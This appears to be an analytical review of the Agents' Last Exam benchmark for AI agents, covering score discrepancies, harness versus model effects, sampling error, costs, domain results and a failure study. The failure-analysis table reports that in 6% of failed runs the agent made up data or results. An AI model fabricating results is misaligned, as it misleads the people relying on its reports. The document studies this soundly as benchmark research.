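Some of the differences also come from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 30.3% to 5.7%, but its version 1.1 run had reasoning switched off. Both MiniMax entries ran at a higher effort setting on version 1.1 than on the archived leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 ran at maximum effort both times, so their results are better evidence that the new set is easier for strong agents.

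The version 1.1 page also has a chart of each harness's best result, with Codex at 25% and Claude Code at 15.8%. This contradicts the leaderboard on the same page, where they reach 42.6% and 43.4%. Most of the chart's figures match the June results, so the chart is probably left over from the original version.

Gemini 4 Carbon has since lost first place. A more recent summary of version 1.1 on Snorkel AI's site lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% (58 of 122 tasks, two more than Gemini 4 Carbon passed), Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The Fable 5.2 figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 122, so it may be an average of several runs or leave some tasks out. The summary doesn't include harnesses or mean scores, and its Fable and Qwen entries have unexplained footnote marks.

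The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller on version 1.1. In June, the best Chinese model in OpenClaw had a little over half the pass rate of GPT-5.5 in the same harness. On version 1.1, Qwen 4 is within a point of the leader. The harnesses differ in the later results, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large change.

### Scores that developers published themselves

Developers often quote ALE results when they release a model, and their numbers can look very different from the ones above. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced that family of models on July 9, reports "a new high of 53.6" for GPT-5.6 Sol in its text and 52.7% in a table further down. On version 1.1, the same model has a pass rate of 30.3% and a mean score of 48.4.

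OpenAI doesn't name the measure, the task set or the harness. A copy of the announcement on the site Tabbit shows that the chart's axis is labelled just "Score". The simplest way to identify the measure is to compare OpenAI's figures, including those from its later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with the archived leaderboard.

| Model | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra announcement | Mean score, original tasks | Pass rate, original tasks |
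|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | | 59.3 | 59.3 | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 55.5 | 55.9 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7 or 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.4 | | 50.7 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | | 49.4 | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9 | | 47.9 | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.2 | | 45.1 | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | | 32.7 | 16.4% |

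OpenAI's figures are clearly mean scores on the original tasks. OpenAI probably ran its own models in the Codex harness, since the archived leaderboard lists identical scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score of 53.6 therefore corresponds to a pass rate of only 30.6%.

Sol's scores of 52.7 and 53.6 may differ because of the effort setting. The 53.6 comes from OpenAI's later announcement, which says its scores are the maximum at any effort. OpenAI puts Sol 11.4 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 at medium effort, or 51.9, so 52.7 could plausibly come from a setting between medium and the highest-scoring one.

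In July, OpenAI reported that Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points. It used a score of 40.5 for Fable 5, close to the roughly 40 implied by that model's June tier scores. The later GPT-6 Astra announcement lists Fable 5 at 48.7, which reduces Sol's lead to 4.9 points.

Other developers have reported the pass rate. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists the 43.2% that Moonshot reported for Kimi 3.1 Pro and the 39.5% that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 4 Argon. Both are within one percentage point of Snorkel AI's pass rates for those models on version 1.1. MiniMax's figure of 29.6% for M3.1 Flash is the model's pass rate on the original tasks.

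In October, Google DeepMind reported a pass rate for Gemini 4 Argon in ALE-Claw, but a November model card instead gave an average score of 75.8 on version 1.1, from a run in Google's own Antigravity harness. OpenAI kept using the original tasks after version 1.1 was available. Its October chart for GPT-6.1 Terra, labeled "v1", ranges from 55.9 at low effort to 60.0 at maximum effort. The same model has a mean score of 69.8 on version 1.1.

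LLM Reference ranks all these numbers in a single list. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a mean score of 52.7 on the original tasks, therefore appears above Kimi 3.1 Pro, with a pass rate of 43.2% on version 1.1. On the same tasks and the same measure, Kimi leads Sol by 43.4% to 30.3%. The site also reports that the top score rose by 32.6 points between October 23 and November 18, which equals the difference between Kimi's pass rate of 43.2 and the Google model's average score of 75.8.

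## Do the rankings reflect the model, the harness or chance?

The June results show real differences between strong and weak models, but they aren't enough to rank the agents near the top. A lead of a few tasks among those agents could come from the model, its harness or luck.

### Does the model matter three times as much?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model accounts for roughly three times as much spread in pass rates as the choice of harness. In the OpenClaw harness, pass rates range from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. With the model fixed, changing the harness produces a spread of 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 (five harnesses) and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 (three).

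The spread across models is 3.4 times the spread across GPT-5.5's harnesses and 2.3 times the spread across Opus 4.7's, so "roughly three times" describes these numbers fairly. But a spread is the highest result minus the lowest, so it tends to grow with the number of results, and there are 14 models but only five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus 4.7. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically are from their average, largely avoids this problem. It is 4.9 points for the models, 1.9 for GPT-5.5's harnesses and 3.7 for Opus 4.7's, which lowers the ratios to 2.5 and 1.3.

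The models compared also vary more in quality than the harnesses do. The OpenClaw comparison includes cheap models such as MiniMax M2.7, while Sun and colleagues limit their claim to "competitive" harnesses. The five best models in OpenClaw are within 7.0 points of each other, and Opus 4.7's scores vary by about as much across harnesses. Someone choosing among leading models therefore has about as much reason to care about the harness as about the model.

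Three models ran in at least three harnesses on the full public set. These are their June pass rates:

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 24.0% | | 7.2% |
| ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| OpenClaw | 21.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Cursor | 20.7% | 20.4% | |
| Droid | 19.1% | 12.8% | |
| Claude Code | | 13.2% | |
| *Spread* | *4.9 points* | *7.6 points* | *13.3 points* |

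The spread for Opus 4.7 is 7.6 points here because Sun and colleagues left Droid out of their comparison. They don't say why, but Droid's run with Opus 4.7 looks faulty. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, it passed 29.1% of Near-Term tasks, spending about 14 minutes on each, but only 3.6% of Full-Spectrum tasks, spending just over three minutes on each. Many of its attempts at Full-Spectrum tasks probably stopped early.

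The effect of the harness depends on the model, so no single number can describe it. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by one task in OpenClaw, 11 points in ALE-Claw and 17 points in Codex. It beat Opus 4.7 by 6 points in OpenClaw and 0.3 points in Cursor.

Some rows differ in effort setting as well as harness. GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort in Cursor and at high effort in OpenClaw, ALE-Claw and Droid, so effort may explain part of the difference between its Cursor score and the other three.

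### The GPT-5.4 anomaly

GPT-5.4 passed 31 tasks in OpenClaw and 11 in Codex, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Sun and colleagues don't explain it. Their harness comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, and their failure analysis covers only Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Codex produced the best result in the June table with GPT-5.5, so they can't dismiss it as a poor harness.

An earlier version of their results, on 149 tasks, has a clue in the mean scores:

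| Tier | GPT-5.4 in Codex | GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 25.9 | 62.2 | 70.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 7.7 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Last-Exam | 0.0 | 8.2 | 13.8 |

GPT-5.4 in Codex averaged 0.0 on the Last-Exam tier, so it earned essentially no partial credit on any of the 35 tasks that the tier had in that version. Even Grok 4.3 averaged 2.0. The agent did run, using 16 hours and $58 on those tasks. One possible explanation is that it often stopped before saving any files, or saved them in the wrong place or format, all of which score 0. That would be a poor fit between this model and this harness, and weak evidence about GPT-5.4's ability to do the work. Confirming this would require the run logs.

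GPT-5.4's score varied by 13.3 points depending on the harness, close to the 16.8-point spread across all 14 models. The claim that models matter three times as much as harnesses depends on leaving GPT-5.4, the case that fits it worst, out of the comparison.

### What other benchmarks found

Results from other studies vary widely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) supports Sun and colleagues. It pools scores from many benchmarks, adjusts for their difficulty, and finds that the range across models is 5.2 times the range across harnesses. But its statistical model assumes that each harness helps every model by the same amount, and GPT-5.4's results on ALE clearly contradict this.

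On the coding benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench, the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4 points), according to *Doc2Harness* (2026). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, which were 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models.

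Two later papers also found that results depend on the pairing of model and harness, as they do in ALE. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, and neither harness was consistently better. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. The same thing happened in the earlier version of the ALE results, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the more expensive Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 17.1% to 14.1%, but lost to it in OpenClaw, 10.1% to 16.1%.

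Sun and colleagues are probably right that a good harness can't make up for a very weak model. The factor of three is much less certain, and it doesn't help in comparing leading models.

### How large is the sampling error?

The public tasks are a small sample of the professional work that ALE is meant to represent. A different set of 152 equally suitable tasks would have given each agent a somewhat different pass rate. Sun and colleagues don't publish a margin of error for this, so the calculations below are independent and use their published pass rates.

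For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the June leader, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 152) = 0.068

The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a 24% pass rate is compatible with a long-run rate of about 17% to 31%.

The margin of error is larger for the difference between two agents than for a single agent's score, because both scores are uncertain. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0%, a difference of 2.0 points, or about three tasks. The margin on that difference is about 9.5 points if the two results are treated as independent. By the same rough test, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 in Codex are clearly worse than the leader, but the rest of the top ten configurations in the June table, which scored 15.8% or higher, are not.

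The true margins could be wider. The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws, but some are variants of the same job, such as extracting staff details from 300 company reports and from 1,500. An agent that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too, so the 152 tasks carry less information than 152 unrelated ones. The group also chose the tasks deliberately rather than at random, and no formula can correct for that.

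Version 1.1 has the same problem, with fewer tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5% and the next two models are within one point of it, but its score has a margin of error of about 9 points.

### Why a task-by-task comparison would be sharper

The 9.5-point margin doesn't reflect the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. If a set happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the difference between them may barely change. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed.

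In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 passed 32 tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 23. The difference of 6.0 points is within the 8.6-point margin for independent results, so a test that assumes independence is inconclusive. The same pass rates would be fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 was better if the two agents had passed 20 of the same tasks, a number invented here for illustration. GPT-5.5 would then have passed 12 tasks that Opus 4.7 failed, and Opus 4.7 would have passed three that GPT-5.5 failed. If the agents were equally good, either one would be equally likely to be the one that passed each of those 15 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 3.5% of the time.

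Even this test shows no clear winner between GPT-5.5 in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, which passed 36 and 33 tasks, rounded down. In the best case for GPT-5.5, it passed every task Fable 5 passed plus three more. Equally good agents would produce a split of 3 to 0 or 0 to 3 a quarter of the time. If they more realistically passed 25 of the same tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 11 that Fable 5 failed, and Fable 5 passed 8 that GPT-5.5 failed. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 65% of the time.

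Sun and colleagues publish heatmaps of each agent's mean score on each task, so they have the data for paired tests, but they don't report any.

### What the repeated runs show

An agent's result can also vary by chance when it repeats the same task. It may find the right menu on one attempt and miss it on the next. Sun and colleagues ran some configurations three times to measure this variation, but they didn't have the budget to do so for all of them.

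In the earlier version of the results, the standard deviation of a tier's mean score was usually 1 to 3 points and at most 5, for OpenHands on the Near-Term Linux tasks. Mean scores are therefore fairly stable when the tasks stay the same, and the choice of tasks is the larger source of uncertainty.

These figures cover only mean scores. Pass rates could be less stable, because a small improvement can turn a near miss into a pass. If an agent had an even chance of passing 16 of the tasks and always got the same result on the rest, the number of tasks it passed would have a standard deviation of two. The difference between two such agents would have a standard deviation of almost three tasks, so a three-task lead could easily disappear on a second attempt.

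Snorkel AI's later figures changed by more than that, most of all for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, whose two results were 11 points apart. That gap is larger than the spread across harnesses for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, though the setup may also have changed.

### Did GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5?

On June 10, the VentureBeat article *Surprise upset* (Franzen, 2026) reported that "GPT-5.5 beats Claude Fable 5" on the new benchmark. GPT-5.5 had the higher published pass rate, but it led by only three tasks, and the headline has two further problems.

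The models ran in different harnesses. Fable 5 ran only in Claude Code, where Opus 4.7 scored 7 points lower than in Cursor, so Fable 5 might also have scored higher in another harness.

Second, Opus 4.8 did some of Fable 5's work. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards were triggered on about 35% of ALE tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. If those were about 65% of the public set, the difference is a single task. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 stepped in. (The figures don't quite fit together. A 35% share of diverted tasks would give an overall rate of 21.0%, but the published one is 22.0%.)

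A user of Fable 5 would have faced the same safeguards, so the combined score is a reasonable measure of the product at the time but a poor measure of the model. The order also changed on the later leaderboard, where Opus 4.8 narrowly led GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on pass rate and Fable 5 had the highest mean score of the three. A better headline would have said that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were roughly level.

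### Cost and time

Costs differed far more than scores. The table gives June estimates of each configuration's model costs for the whole public set. The cost per pass includes money spent on failed tasks.

| Harness and model | Mean score | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 40.5 | $2,402 | $15.80 | about $72 |
| ALE-Claw, Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | $1,164 | $7.66 | about $42 |
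| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 45.8 | $326 | $2.14 | about $9 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 38.5 | $87 | $0.57 | about $3 |

Fable 5 cost almost 28 times as much as Composer 2.5, but its mean score was only 2 points higher. Costs differ partly because of prices and partly because of how much text the models process. In ALE-Claw, Opus 4.7 used about four times as many tokens (the small units of text that developers charge for) as GPT-5.5.

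Time was just as loosely related to score. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 took about 51 hours, or 20 minutes a task. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 took 466 hours, about three hours a task, and had a mean score of 37.2. The later leaderboard lists 179 hours and a much higher pass rate for Opus 4.8, so something other than the work itself probably slowed the June run.

The cost estimates are also rough. The estimate for Composer 2.5 rose from $87 to $177 on the later leaderboard, while its pass rate stayed at 20.4%.

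Sun and colleagues conclude that higher spending doesn't reliably lead to better results. This is sound advice for choosing between agents, since the most expensive one in June was not the best. But they compared different models at different prices, so their finding doesn't show whether a given agent would do better with a larger budget.

Comparing tasks within one agent can also wrongly suggest that spending more causes failure, because hard tasks tend to cost more and fail more often. On the later leaderboard, Fable 5 cost about $15 per Near-Term task and passed 37.3%, but cost about $55 per Last-Exam task and passed 7.9%.

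A better test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with different budgets. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-6.1 Terra, whose mean score rose by about four points between low and maximum effort. The later runs of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also cost more and scored higher than the June ones, though other conditions may have changed too. Extra effort seems to help, but the gain can be small compared with the difference between models.

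Token use varies as much on version 1.1. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same pass rate, but Snorkel AI lists 8.5 million output tokens for Kimi and 21.5 million for Opus. GPT-6 Astra used 5.1 million and passed one fewer task.

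## In which occupations and kinds of task did agents do well or badly?

Agents did best in computing and mathematics. They did worst in education, but that result probably comes from only a handful of tasks. Sun and colleagues compared domains for two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and found that both had similar strong and weak fields. These are their approximate mean scores from June:

- Computational mathematics and agriculture/environment: 55 to 85
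- Business and law: 50 to 55
- Education: below 25

The other domains, including health, engineering, the sciences and visual media, fell between business and education. Sun and colleagues left out transport because it had so few tasks.

The domain scores are mean scores, not pass rates. Both models had overall mean scores of about 41 but passed only 19% to 24% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's domain scores are averaged over five harnesses, while Fable 5's come only from Claude Code.

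Scoring methods also differ between fields, so a gap in scores between two fields can partly reflect the scoring. Most finance and accounting tasks give credit for each correct value in a table, while most cybersecurity tasks require one exact answer.

### How low were the fields in the middle?

Sun and colleagues describe the top and bottom of the range in numbers but not the middle, where most of the tasks are. A rough estimate is possible from the overall mean of 41, if the June tasks had about the same mix of domains as version 1.1. Computing and business have 19 tasks each out of 122 in that version. If they averaged at least 55 and 50, the other 84 tasks must have averaged about 36 or less:

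(122 × 41 − 19 × 55 − 19 × 50) / 84 ≈ 36

Nearly all of those 84 tasks are in health, engineering, the sciences and visual media. A typical task in these fields therefore earned about a third of the available credit, and the relatively good results in computing and business raised the overall average.

### How many tasks each domain has

Snorkel AI lists the number of public tasks per domain for version 1.1. The June set was somewhat larger, with 152 tasks, so its counts would have differed slightly.

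| Domain | Public tasks, v1.1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 19 | Turn a company's annual filing into structured data |
| Computing and mathematics | 19 | Find out why a payment system is failing |
| Health and medicine | 19 | Compare the survival of lung cancer patients with and without a mutation |
| Engineering | 16 | Lay out a circuit board from a schematic |
| Physical sciences | 14 | |
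| Life sciences | 12 | Find the variants in a whole genome |
| Visual media | 11 | Write a shot-by-shot video storyboard |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 3 | |
| Education and information | 2 | |
| Law | 2 | Calculate legal fees from a billing register |
| Transport and safety | 2 | |
| Other | 2 | |
| Social sciences | 1 | |

Six of the 13 domains have only 12 tasks between them. Agriculture and the environment, one of the two fields where agents did best in June, isn't listed as a domain. It is probably part of "other", which has two tasks.

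A domain with two tasks can only have a pass rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Its mean score can take more values but is still very uncertain. GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw passed 23% of all tasks and averaged about 30 points on the rest. Even if every failed task had scored exactly 30, the standard deviation of its task scores would be about 29 points. With that standard deviation, the usual 95% margin of error is about 13 points for a domain with 19 tasks and about 41 points for a domain with two.

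Education scored at least 25 points below business, but if it had only two or three tasks in June, one easier task could have closed much of the gap. The good results in law and agriculture are just as uncertain. Computing and business are too close to rank if computing was near the bottom of its range. Computing's lead over the large middle group of fields is probably real, because it is at least 19 points by the estimate above and the margin of error is about 15.

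These results don't support a claim about any single occupation. The list of fields comes from 117 occupation codes, so the June set averaged 1.3 tasks per code. A result in "health and medicine" combines the work of radiologists, statisticians and others, so it provides very little evidence of how well agents do any one of those jobs.

### Does the order of domains hold on the private tasks?

As a check using far more tasks, Sun and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool and compared its pass rate in each domain with its pass rate on the public tasks. The two sets of pass rates had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they lie on a straight line. Most domains had higher pass rates in the full pool because the private tasks include a larger share of easy ones.

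This is better evidence for differences between domains than the public scores alone, but it covers only one agent and the correlation is imprecise. With 13 domains, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.97. Opus 4.7 passed only about 20 public tasks across those domains in this harness, so its public pass rate in each domain depends on very few successes. The full pool also includes the public tasks, which raises the correlation slightly.

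Sun and colleagues conclude that the public tasks reflect how hard each domain is. That seems fair for the broad pattern, but it doesn't make the result for a domain with two public tasks reliable. They also show the full-pool results only in a chart for one agent, and don't give full-pool scores for GPT-5.5 or Fable 5.

### How many fields could one agent handle?

The Full-Spectrum tier has one sample task from each of 55 subdomains. GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw had the best June result, passing 13 tasks (23.6%). The weakest configurations passed two.

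In the Cursor harness, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed 11 of these tasks and Composer 2.5 passed 10. Composer 2.5 comes from a company that makes coding tools, so one might expect it to fall behind on a sample that is mostly not about software. It was one task behind. (The three models may have passed different tasks, since equal totals don't show that they have the same strengths.)

### Where the models differ

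Although GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had similar profiles, the speaker in the June talk stressed that no agent was best everywhere. According to Snorkel AI's transcript, GPT-5.5 led in visual media, and Claude models were weaker in the life sciences and visual media than their coding benchmark results suggest. The transcript attributes some of this to "Claude 4.5" and compares it with "Claude 3.7", but neither name appears in the published results, so these are probably transcription errors. The speaker gave no scores for these domains.

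The speaker attributed the weaker Claude results to gaps in ability and to safety refusals that forced the group to retry some tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards screened Fable 5's prompts for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. On ALE, they flagged science questions and switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. Refusals could matter a lot in science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93% for Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

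The safeguards affected 35% of ALE tasks, and health, the life sciences and the physical sciences make up a similar share (37%) of version 1.1. Most of the affected tasks may therefore have come from these fields, although some were probably cybersecurity tasks in the computing domain.

The tasks affected by the switch to Opus 4.8 were no harder than the rest for GPT-5.5. Its pass rate was about 24% both overall and on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, so it must have been about 24% on the affected tasks too. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together passed 17.6% of the affected tasks. Fable 5's drop therefore probably came from the switch, from a weakness of Claude models in these fields, or from both. The difference is only about four tasks out of 53, so chance could also explain it.

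Refusals are less likely to explain the visual media results, because the safeguards don't screen for that subject. If Claude models really were behind there, the cause was more likely ability or the harness. But version 1.1 has only 11 visual media tasks, and only a large lead on about that many tasks would mean much.

### Data work and visual work

A domain can contain very different kinds of work. In the lung cancer task, the agent downloads public data, selects patients and runs standard survival statistics, which a programmer with some training in statistics could do. In another health task, it opens nine chest X-rays in the viewer MicroDicom and decides which of two readers drew the better box around an area of collapsed lung. The lung cancer task has less in common with this one than with a finance task in which the agent writes a program to price stock options.

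Sun and colleagues describe five runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in detail, and none of them passed. The mould simulation, which scored 0.476, did best. These are the other four:

| Task | What the agent produced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rig a still 3D figure and copy a singer's movements from a video | A working animation of about 4 seconds, compared with 13.6 in the original | 0.43 |
| Choose between two readers' markings on nine chest X-rays | All three required tables, but with many wrong answers | 0.33 |
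| Replace the green screen behind a bird to match a reference image | A video of a bird against the sky that didn't match | 0 |
| Turn an orchestral recording into a printed score | A music file, without a confirmed score or screenshot | 0 |

All four runs depend on looking or listening closely. But Sun and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for visual work. The orchestral result is also weak evidence of how well the agent listens, because a run can fail that task on missing files alone.

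Sun and colleagues cover more cases in their ranking of Last-Exam tier tasks by average score across all agents. Almost no agent passed any task in this tier, so the order mostly reflects partial credit. The task names indicate what each one involves.

| Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|
| Rebuild a tabletop scene in the 3D program Blender | Turn 2D drawings into a 3D model of a building |
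| Find the equilibrium of a game (in the mathematical sense) | Calculate how silicon absorbs light |
| Reproduce a study of bias | Calculate how the atoms in a crystal vibrate |
| Extract data from a company's annual filing | Navigate a simplified game level |

Agents did worse at calculating light absorption and atomic vibrations than on the Blender task, even though researchers normally do these calculations with scripts and typed commands. A simple division between code and graphical software therefore doesn't fit this list. Blender also accepts scripts, so an agent can do much of that work through code. The physics calculations require a long series of correct technical choices, and an early mistake may leave nothing worth partial credit, while a rebuilt scene can resemble the original even if some of it is wrong. The ranking could reflect either the difficulty of the work or how easily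 an agent can earn partial credit.

Manufacturing was another weak area. The speaker in the June talk said that no agent scored above 10% on the chain of work from blueprint to simulation to cutting path, and that none passed. The 10% must be some kind of average, because the mould simulation run scored 47.6% on one of these steps. The mould task is in the upper third of the Last-Exam ranking, and the cutting path task is in the lower half. Agents could do some of the simulation work but rarely produced a cutting path that earned much credit.

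### Command-line work

GPT-5.5 in Codex did about as well on Windows tasks as on Linux tasks. It passed 23.3% of the 105 Linux tasks in ALE-CLI and 24.0% of the full set, which implies about 12 passes on the 47 Windows tasks, or 26%.

This rules out Windows software as the main reason for the low overall pass rate. It doesn't show that graphical work is as easy as command-line work, because the Linux machines also have graphical programs, agents often avoid the graphical interface even on tasks meant for it, and the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

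The gap is much larger with Terminal-Bench, where the same agent passed 82%, 59 points more than on ALE. The model and harness were the same, so the gap comes mainly from differences between the tasks. Sun and colleagues say that ALE's tasks are substantially harder and need longer sessions. They estimate that a person would take minutes to hours on a Terminal-Bench task and hours to weeks on an ALE task. Terminal-Bench also covers far fewer fields, and its developers wrote the tasks themselves.

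An agent could fail an ALE task because it doesn't know the field, because it loses track during a long job, or because the scoring program requires several exact files. The comparison can't separate these causes. The agent's mean score on the Linux tasks was about 44, so it often completed part of a task.

The gap between Terminal-Bench and ALE scores also depends on the edition of Terminal-Bench. An agent that scores 82% has little room left to improve, and later editions are harder. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On ALE version 1.1, the same models passed 43.4% and 42.6% of tasks. The gaps are now 21 and 16 points, but because both tests have changed since June, these figures don't show that agents have closed most of the original gap.

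### Is training on code the reason?

Sun and colleagues suggest that the pattern across domains "likely reflects" both that models are more capable in some fields than in others and that their training includes far more tool use in code-related fields than in specialized professional work. The first reason mostly restates the result. The second could explain it, but they didn't test it, and a proper test would require details of the training data that developers rarely publish.

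The high scores in computing fit the training-data explanation, as does the similarity between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 if OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on a similar mix of work. But the two models would also look alike if the education and engineering tasks were harder, or if their scoring programs were stricter. Results from human experts working under the same conditions would help distinguish these explanations, but Sun and colleagues have none. If experts also scored much lower on engineering tasks than on computing tasks, training data would be a less convincing explanation.

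This explanation fits agriculture and the physics calculations less well. Agriculture isn't an obvious coding field, although its few tasks could be data analysis. The physics calculations are close to coding, but agents still did badly on them, so experience with scripts and commands can't be enough without knowledge of the subject.

Results from other benchmarks on Snorkel AI's site only partly fit the training explanation. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks on MBABench 2.0, which asks for financial models in spreadsheets, and 47.6% of a set of difficult coding tasks, as the explanation would predict. But it passed 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the tasks come from researchers' own work. Each benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, so these scores can't be used to rank the fields either. A fairer test would keep the kind of work the same and change only the subject,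 for example by asking for the same statistical analysis of medical data, legal records and software logs.

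## Why did the agents fail?

Agents most often failed because they chose a poor plan, lacked specialist knowledge or stopped too early, according to an analysis by Sun and colleagues. Bugs, wrong file formats and trouble with graphical software caused less than a quarter of the failures. The analysis covers only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and AI systems categorized the failures, so the shares are rough.

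### How the failure study worked

Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, passed 20 of the 152 public tasks and failed about 132. Sun and colleagues analysed the failures in two stages.

First, OpenAI's Codex reviewed the records of each failed run, including a log of the agent's actions and the output of the scoring program. It then summarized the task, what the agent did right and wrong, and its score. Codex had to cite a file for every claim and separate confirmed errors from guesses. To save money, it was told not to read the full transcript.

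GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then read each summary and assigned the failure to a category. These are the shares of the failures that could be classified:

| Group | Category | Share | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | 30% | The agent broke an explicit instruction or chose a fundamentally wrong method, for reasons other than ignorance of the field |
| | Stopping early | 17% | The agent gave up or didn't produce the required files |
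| Understanding (31%) | Gap in domain knowledge | 25% | The agent lacked specialist expertise |
| | Invention | 6% | The agent made up data or results |
| Execution (22%) | Wrong output format | 10% | The output had the wrong format, location or structure |
| | Bugs | 8% | The agent made errors in logic, calculation or data processing |
| | Trouble with the graphical interface | 4% | The tools for using windows or a browser failed |

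The table excludes runs that hit time or computing limits. Sun and colleagues count trouble with the graphical interface as an execution error, although they define it as an outside problem unrelated to the agent's ability. Without it, execution errors are 18%.

The same percentages appear in the earlier version of the results, on 149 tasks, so the study probably predates the final task set.

### Is domain knowledge the bottleneck?

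In their main text, Sun and colleagues conclude that "the dominant bottleneck is domain knowledge rather than execution capability". They base this on understanding and approach errors, which together account for 78% of failures. But in their appendix, they attribute only 25% of failures to gaps in domain knowledge. The largest group is approach errors, defined as cases where the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan.

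The figures better support the second half of the claim, that execution was not the main problem, but even this depends on how the failures are grouped. "Stopping early" includes runs where the agent didn't produce the required files, which could just as well be a failure of execution. If "stopping early" were counted as execution, execution would be the largest group at 39%, ahead of understanding at 31% and wrong strategy at 30%.

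The boundary between wrong strategy and missing knowledge is also unclear. GPT-4o's instructions for the domain knowledge category were: "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake? If yes, classify here." An expert would avoid nearly every mistake in the table, including saving a file in the wrong place or giving up halfway. Applied literally, the rule would put most failures under domain knowledge, but GPT-4o put three-quarters of the failures in other categories, so it must have used a narrower standard than the written one.

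Wrong strategy (30%) leads domain knowledge (25%) by only about seven runs, so moving four runs from the first category to the second would reverse the order. Sun and colleagues don't report whether people checked any of GPT-4o's labels, or how many failures it couldn't classify. Each failure gets only one label, although a long run can go wrong in several ways.

Codex's summaries add more uncertainty. They include "inferred" scoring criteria, so Codex sometimes had to guess what the agent should have done. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with a firmer basis, on a benchmark of small games. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each game, then had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. A similar study of ALE would need experts to write out how they did each task.

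Sun and colleagues also attribute both understanding and approach errors to the model rather than the harness. They can't show this from one configuration, and their other results suggest it is only partly true. Opus 4.7 passed 31 tasks in Cursor, so at least 11 of its failures in Claude Code were on tasks that it passed in another harness. Luck may explain some of these failures, but a lack of knowledge in the model can't explain them all. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, finds that adding more scaffolding, the software around a model, doesn't consistently make agents more reliable.

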